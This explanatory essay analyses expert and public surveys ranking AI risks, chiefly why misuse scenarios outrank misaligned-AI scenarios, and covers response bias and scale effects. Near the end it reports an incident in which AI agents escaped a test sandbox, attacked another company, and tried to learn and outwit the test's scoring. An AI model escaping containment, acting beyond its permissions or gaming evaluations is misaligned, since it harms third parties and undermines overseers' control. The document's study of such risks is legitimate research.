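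In the preprint, Grace and colleagues described these questions as being about "the alignment problem". The journal article uses the more cautious label "Russell's description of a key concern". The change is sensible, because a researcher can agree that AI systems often do what people ask rather than what they want, and consider this a very important research problem, without expecting it to end in catastrophe. Russell's problem includes, for example, a recommendation system that makes its users angry. The question also came with an argument for taking the problem seriously, while each scenario had only a one-line description. Both differences could make the 54% higher than the share concerned about the catastrophe.

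The answers about power-seeking suggest that many researchers thought a catastrophe from misaligned AI fairly unlikely by the 2040s. They don't suggest that researchers thought such a catastrophe would do less harm than misuse, or that its probability multiplied by its harm was smaller. The median of 10% for loss of control counts against that last possibility. Most of the answers fit the explanation that researchers thought misaligned AI was a real problem but unlikely to become a catastrophe within thirty years. They could have thought so because of the number of steps involved, and the word "catastrophe" in the scenario would have made those steps count more heavily in the ratings.

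### From wider concern to the likelier catastrophe

Someone might conclude from the ratings that misuse is more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. More researchers were concerned about misuse than about misaligned AI.
2. Researchers are therefore more concerned about misuse on the whole.
3. If they are more concerned about misuse, they think it is likelier to happen.
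4. If misuse is likelier to happen, it is likelier to cause a catastrophe.
5. Researchers are right about this.

Both misuse scenarios ranked above both wrong-goals scenarios in the share of researchers who expressed concern and in the share who expressed extreme concern. These ratings don't show which scenarios researchers thought were more likely, because a rating of concern can also reflect how severe they thought a scenario would be or how much attention they thought it needed.

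Even if they had rated pure likelihood, the step from a likely scenario to a likely catastrophe would fail, because neither misuse scenario has to end in one. The relevant calculation is:

probability of catastrophe from a scenario = probability of the scenario × probability that it leads to catastrophe

Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that authoritarian rulers will use AI to control their populations by 2053 and thinks there is a 1% chance that this leads to a catastrophe on the scale of a major war. The chance of catastrophe from this scenario is then 0.95 × 0.01, or about 1%. If the same researcher gives the misaligned-AI scenario only a 3% chance, the chance of catastrophe from it is also 3%, about three times as high, because that scenario includes a catastrophe by definition.

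Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions". Respondents' answers differed greatly from one another and shifted with apparently unimportant changes in wording.

The conclusion may still be true. With different numbers, the same calculation would put misuse first, and engineered viruses are an obvious way for people to cause a catastrophe on purpose. But respondents never gave a probability for a catastrophe through misuse, and subtracting the loss-of-control answers from the any-cause answers doesn't provide one, because the result is negative. A future survey would need to ask how likely each source is to kill, say, a hundred million people by a given year.

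### Whether concern about misaligned AI was narrower but deeper

The scenario in which an AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh by share of "extreme" answers, behind both misuse scenarios, and the other scenario about wrong goals ranked lower still. So the claim that fewer people worried about misaligned AI but those who did worried more is false if it means that misaligned AI drew more "extreme" answers.

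Another version of the claim compares only the people who were concerned about each scenario, by dividing the extreme share by the concern share. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of raters called false information an extreme concern, 27% said this about the misaligned AI catastrophe, and the catastrophe had a concern share of 45%. Then 58% of the people concerned about false information (50 ÷ 86) and 60% of those concerned about the catastrophe (27 ÷ 45) would have chosen "extreme". Concern about misaligned AI would be less common but slightly more intense among those who had it, even though far fewer raters overall would have called it extreme.

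The published text doesn't include the figures needed to tell whether concerned researchers were more likely to answer "extreme" for the misaligned AI catastrophe than for false information. If 45% of researchers were concerned about the catastrophe, this was true as long as it received more than about half as many "extreme" answers as false information. That would also support the idea that researchers were divided about misaligned AI, because few concerned researchers would answer "extreme" for a scenario that most people find mildly worrying.

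The scale stops at "extreme", so the ratings can't distinguish levels of concern above that. A minority of respondents were very worried about losing control of AI, but the survey had no similar question about misuse. Its results therefore can't show whether concern about misaligned AI ran deeper than concern about misuse, such as engineered pandemics.

### How one researcher can hold both views

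A hypothetical researcher gives loss of control a 10% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity. She thinks advanced AI will probably take a long time, so she puts 1 percentage point of that risk before 2053 and the other 9 after. She adds 2 points for lesser catastrophes from misaligned AI before 2053, bringing her estimate for the survey's scenario to 3%. She is also 99% sure that AI will make it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes. If she rates the scenarios by how likely they are in the next thirty years, she can consistently choose "extreme concern" for false information and "a little concern" for the catastrophe.

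She could also reach the same answers by rating the scenarios according to where attention would be most useful in 2023. Or her 10% may come mostly from a future in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that work as intended, and later find they can't take those decisions back. The loss-of-control question covers that outcome because humans would be unable to control AI, but the two scenarios about wrong goals do not.

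Her answers are much harder to defend if she rates scenarios by expected harm. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. Suppose she expects false information to kill a million people by 2053, which is a high figure, though deaths are a crude measure of its harm. The expected loss from extinction would be smaller only if its chance before 2053 were below 1 in 8,000, so she would have to put almost all of her 10% after 2053. She could do that if she were sure that dangerous AI is more than thirty years away, but few people who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 could be sure of that. She could also put most of her 10% on disempowerment and think it much less bad than extinction, though the question specifies "similarly" severe disempowerment.

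The survey may include many researchers who gave loss of control a probability of 10% or more but were less concerned about the catastrophe than about false information, or it may include none. At least 15% of raters were concerned about false information but not about the catastrophe, and 51% of the people who answered the loss-of-control question gave 10% or more. These shares add up to only 66%, so the two groups don't have to overlap. It is possible, though unlikely, that no researcher held both views and that the apparent conflict is entirely between different people.

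The anonymised data can settle this, because about 340 people both rated the scenarios and answered the loss-of-control question. Each belongs in one cell of this table:

| Probability of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | Rated the catastrophe below false information | Rated it the same or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | Holds both views | Worried about control in both answers |
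| Below 10% | Less worried about control in both answers | Gave a lower probability but a high rating |

The top left cell would show how many researchers rated misaligned AI as less concerning than deepfakes but gave loss of control at least a 10% chance of ending or disempowering humanity. With about 340 people in the table, the share in that cell would have a margin of error of at most 5.3 percentage points, small enough to tell a common combination from a rare one.

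Dividing the people in the top row by when they expect HLMI would help explain the combination. If the thirty-year limit is the reason, those who expect HLMI after 2053 should be more likely than those who expect it sooner to rate the catastrophe below false information. Only about 100 people in that row would have a usable HLMI forecast, so a small difference would be hard to detect. A less exact version could use the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI, which nearly all of the 1,345 raters gave. It would include about four times as many people, but it wouldn't separate loss of control from other causes.

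## Whether the ranking holds among other respondents and in later surveys

AI Impacts asked researchers about the scenarios again in December 2024, and the order at the top hardly changed. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents rated false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% and 43% said the same of the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals. In a 2026 study where experts had to pick their three greatest worries, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, and misaligned AI was outside the top five. The main weakness of both ESPAI editions is non-response. About 85% of the researchers the team could reach in 2023 did not respond, nor did about 90% of those it invited in 2024.

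### Who answered in 2023

To look for participation bias, Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who answered the survey with 589 who didn't. Most groups responded at similar rates. The two clear exceptions were researchers working in industry, who were only 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and women, who were 66% as common.

These imbalances matter only if the underrepresented groups rate the scenarios differently from other researchers, and even then the effect is small. Suppose that 20% of responders worked in industry. The share among non-responders would then be 33% (20 ÷ 0.61). If the share concerned about a scenario were ten percentage points higher among industry researchers than among everyone else, it would be 1.3 points higher among non-responders than among responders. For women, assuming they made up 10% of responders, the same calculation gives a difference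 of half a point.

A larger bias could come from how worried researchers already were about AI, which their web pages don't show. A reader called lilly raised this in a comment on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She suspected that many researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk never opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who did. Scientific American suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist perspective. The team's main defence is that the invitation didn't mention risk, though anyone who recognised the name AI Impacts could have guessed that the survey would ask about it.

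*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may have a different bias, over-representing researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, which could make them either more worried about misaligned AI or more hopeful in general.

### How much the missing researchers could change

If 15% of researchers answered and 85% did not, the concern share for the whole group is:

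share for everyone = 0.15 × share among responders + 0.85 × share among non-responders

Of those who responded, 86% were concerned about false information. The share among everyone invited would fall below half only if fewer than 44% of non-responders were concerned, about half the rate among responders. That seems unlikely for a harm as familiar as deepfakes.

The order of authoritarian control and the misaligned-AI catastrophe is less secure. Authoritarian control probably led by at least 23 points among the responders, but the non-responders far outnumber them and would cancel that lead if they rated the catastrophe as more concerning by only about four points. The critics suspect the reverse. If the missing researchers are the ones who find AI risk overblown, they would probably be much less concerned than the responders about a system with the wrong goals and only slightly less concerned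 about deepfakes or dictators. Correcting for them would widen the gap between misuse and misaligned AI. The same bias would make the survey's extinction estimates too high.

Self-selection can change such estimates a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives it as one likely reason for the much higher estimates at the Harvard event described earlier. ESPAI's invitations went to a list of published authors, so its respondents had much less opportunity to select themselves.

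Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If people preoccupied with the subject had been much more likely to respond, that share should have been higher, although nobody knows what it was among the non-responders. Their small number also limits how much they could have affected the ratings. Even if all of them were concerned about every scenario, removing them would lower the share concerned about false information from 86% to 84%, and would lower a share of 45% for the catastrophe to 39%.

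A more direct check would compare the answers of people who had thought a lot about the subject with those of people who had thought less about it. Grace and colleagues' appendix includes such a comparison for extremely bad outcomes of HLMI, but its two tables contradict each other, as described earlier. Neither can be used as evidence of participation bias until someone recalculates them from the anonymised data. Those data do support the main extinction result. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* uses them and gives the same any-cause median and mean as the article, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. It doesn't recalculate the contradictory tables.

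Grace and colleagues ran none of these checks on the scenario ratings. They compared the backgrounds of responders and non-responders, and they broke down answers about long-run outcomes and extinction by how much respondents had thought about the subject. Anyone with the data could check whether industry researchers, women or people who had thought about it a great deal ranked the eleven scenarios differently.

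The shortage of industry researchers in the survey is the most important gap to check. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those from frontier laboratories, the companies building the most advanced systems. If that difference holds more widely, a sample with too few industry researchers may understate concern about scenarios that need very capable AI. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate the size of that effect.

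### The public and earlier researchers

The American public's leading worry in 2023 was much the same as the researchers'. Grace and colleagues cite a YouGov poll in which 85% of respondents were concerned about deepfakes and a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which about 80% were concerned about misinformation. The first figure is within a point of the researchers' 86%, but this is partly a coincidence, since the polls used different wordings and answer scales, and "concerned" may mean less worry than "substantial concern". The polls do suggest that the researchers didn't need technical knowledge to put false information first.

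More recent polling asks about extinction directly. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a September 2026 poll, taken soon after public warnings from people in the industry, saw a moderate risk. The poll doesn't rank this risk against others.

Researchers' own views before ChatGPT are harder to compare. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. The survey covered whom researchers trusted to manage AI and which military uses they would oppose, but not the eleven scenarios. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues' working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, such as logistics. They therefore felt strongly about one kind of deliberate harm four years before ESPAI's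 questions about misuse. In the 2019 survey, 68% also wanted AI safety to have more priority, close to ESPAI's 70% in 2023.

The choice of experts has mattered in older surveys too. Astral Codex Ten describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people working in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at about 7%. ESPAI recruits almost entirely from ordinary technical researchers.

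### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts published the fourth edition of ESPAI in September 2026, under the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. It believes that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

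The survey repeated the scenario ratings and the extinction questions. In the table, the combined 2023 share for the three extinction wordings is a weighted average of their separate results, and a dash means no figure has been published.

| Result | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False information: concern share | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion: concern share | 79% | 77% |
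| Dangerous groups, authoritarian control, inequality: concern shares | 73%, 73%, 71% | All between 69% and 72% |
| The two wrong-goals scenarios: concern shares | – | 46% and 43% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause: median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| All three extinction wordings: gave 10% or more | 47% | 51% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 70% | 72% |

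False information and manipulation again ranked first and second, and the next three scenarios were again too close to separate. Concern about false information fell by three points, which is within the 3.2-point margin of error for that change if about half the respondents rated the scenarios, as in 2023.

The 46% and 43% are the more valuable figures because the 2023 article never printed shares for the scenarios about misaligned AI. Portfolio shortens the scenarios' names, which leaves a little doubt about which figure belongs to which, but the lower one appears to belong to the catastrophe. Both were under half, and between 23 and 29 points below the two clear cases of misuse. This strengthens the earlier conclusion that the catastrophe probably fell short of half in 2023 as well. If it had passed half then, concern about it would have had to drop by more than four points in fourteen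 months, which is more than the rounded figures allow for any of the top five scenarios.

The median for extinction from any cause doubled from 5% to 10%, but, as in 2023, a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. Across all three wordings, the share of respondents giving 10% or more rose by about four percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.2. The combined mean rose from 16.6% to 18.2%, which is also only just outside its margin of error if the answers were as widely spread as before. Researchers had probably become somewhat more worried about extinction, but not nearly twice as worried. These figures don't show whether the loss-of-control question again drew higher answers than the any-cause question.

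Opinion on the pace of development also shifted slightly. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster progress than at present, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress. In 2023, 38% chose faster progress and 35% slower. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

The 2024 survey shows that the ranking didn't depend on the month of the 2023 survey or the particular researchers randomly selected for it. It can't show whether participation bias affected the ranking, because the same organisers contacted a similar population in the same way and an even smaller share replied. If unconcerned researchers tended not to reply in 2023, the same could have happened in 2024.

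### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes close to an independent test, which would need different organisers, different experts and a different question. Its team ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, give their reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Reading other people's reasons can help experts correct a misunderstanding of the question, which ESPAI respondents had no chance to do, but it can also pull them towards the majority view.

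The experts rated the severity of a risk only if it fell within their expertise. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, once for a future in which organisations and governments carry on as now and once for a future in which they take practical, affordable precautions. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. All the experts then chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24.

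| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, as now | With precautions | Among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | – | Outside top five |
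| AI misalignment | Outside top five | About 17% | 9% | Outside top five |

Disinformation and influence (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%) complete the top five concerns. The figure for misalignment fell eight points to 9% when the experts assumed precautions, so it was 17% without that assumption.

The experts' top concern was weapons and cyberattacks, the clearest case of misuse on the list, and misalignment was outside the top five. The study agrees with ESPAI on that point, but it puts weapons ahead of disinformation, whereas ESPAI's researchers put false information well ahead of engineered viruses. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because the gap between 26.8% and 22.1% amounts to about 13 people and each figure has a margin of error of roughly five points. The study also splits the subject of ESPAI's deepfake scenario among several entries, since its "false information"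 entry covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently.

Misalignment's rank probably understates how much it worried experts, partly because it overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". That category covers systems that could cause mass harm through deception or by copying themselves, whether a person misuses them or the system has the wrong goals. Some experts who were worried about misaligned AI may have recorded that worry under that category.

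The other reason lies in how the study measures severity. Misalignment had a lower mean severity than false information but a higher estimated chance of catastrophe, 17% against 12.8%. Two invented distributions show how both can be true:

| Level of harm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (catastrophic) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 4% | 10% | 37% | 36% | 13% | 3.44 |
| Misalignment | 20% | 10% | 23% | 30% | 17% | 3.14 |

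In this example, misalignment has a larger chance of causing almost no harm and also a larger chance of disaster. The mean treats each step between levels as equal, but the steps cover very different amounts of harm. The study's "substantial" level involves fewer than a hundred casualties, and its catastrophic level more than a million deaths. Ranking the two risks by expected deaths would give nearly all the weight to the last column and put misalignment first. However, the difference between 17% for misalignment and 12.8% for false information is uncertain, because the 95% interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

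All these probabilities look high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, one that kills 800 million people. The different definitions explain part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

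### Why choosing three gives a different order

ESPAI's respondents could express serious concern about all eleven scenarios, while the Delphi experts could each choose only three of 24 risks. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so the 26.8% who chose weapons is a little over twice that level.

Limiting respondents to three choices hides concerns that are common but rarely make the top three. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 80 find false information seriously concerning and 30 find misaligned AI seriously concerning. ESPAI's question would put false information ahead, 80% to 30%. Suppose that 60 of the 80 have three greater worries, while all 30 who are concerned about misaligned AI put it in their top three. With the same opinions, the limited choice would put misaligned AI ahead, 30% to 20%.

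The Delphi study made experts choose among risks, whereas ESPAI let respondents rate as many scenarios as highly as they liked. If a minority of experts were intensely concerned about misaligned AI, that risk should have ranked higher in the Delphi study, but it stayed outside the top five. This is evidence against the idea that ESPAI's ratings hid such a minority. However, the Delphi study asked about only five years, so experts who expected a disaster in the 2040s had good reason to choose other risks.

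An even narrower question produced an even lower figure. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in summer 2024. Portfolio reports that in what appears to be the same survey, only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main worry. Portfolio rightly adds that this doesn't contradict ESPAI, since the question asked only for a main worry.

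### Other surveys of experts since 2023

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024, together with 5,410 American adults. Like ESPAI, it asked about each concern separately. Among the experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 55% about biased decisions and 25% about job losses. These concerns fall in the same order by the share of ESPAI's researchers who were extremely concerned, although Pew asked about ordinary job losses and ESPAI about near-full automation. The public was about as worried as the experts about inaccurate information (66%) and bias (55%) but more than twice as worried about jobs (56%). According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

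The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed raised dangers that the eleven scenarios barely touch. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and about rapid progress out of public view at a few companies. ESPAI's closest scenarios are about authoritarian rulers and economic inequality, but neither describes a company that gains power over everyone else because its AI improves its own successors. Power centralisation also came second among the Delphi experts' concerns. A list drawn up today would very likely include it, but ESPAI's ranking doesn't show where respondents would have placed it in 2023.

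### What the 2023 respondents could not have known

Evidence about manipulation has become much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade considerably increased its effect on people's opinions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This links ESPAI's two leading scenarios, because a campaign that uses AI to change minds may spread falsehoods even if its organisers don't intend to. However, the experiments measured changes of opinion after conversations that people had agreed to have, and did not test whether AI could steer the opinion of a whole country.

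The evidence on engineered viruses is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main test. AI-generated laboratory protocols have improved, however. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports findings on their feasibility by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Scores for bacteriology and virology passed the institute's threshold of five out of ten during 2025, and bacteriology was close to nine by 2026. A researcher who rated this scenario as an extreme concern in 2023 was relying on a forecast that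 the trial doesn't yet support, though the models it tested are already more than a year old.

The largest change concerns AI acting against its developers' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the investigation that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack without being asked to, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it. In 2023 a researcher could reasonably regard unauthorised action on this scale as speculation. The attack was not a catastrophe, and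 the agents were pursuing a good score rather than power over people, but it removes one reason to treat the wrong-goals scenarios as purely hypothetical.

The December 2024 ESPAI answers predate all of this evidence. The only known poll of researchers since July 2026 was much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Most of them still saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, but 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what may be the same poll and reports that more than half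 of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. With 103 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of error of almost ten points even if the sample was random. Cybernews also didn't ask them to rate ESPAI's eleven scenarios.
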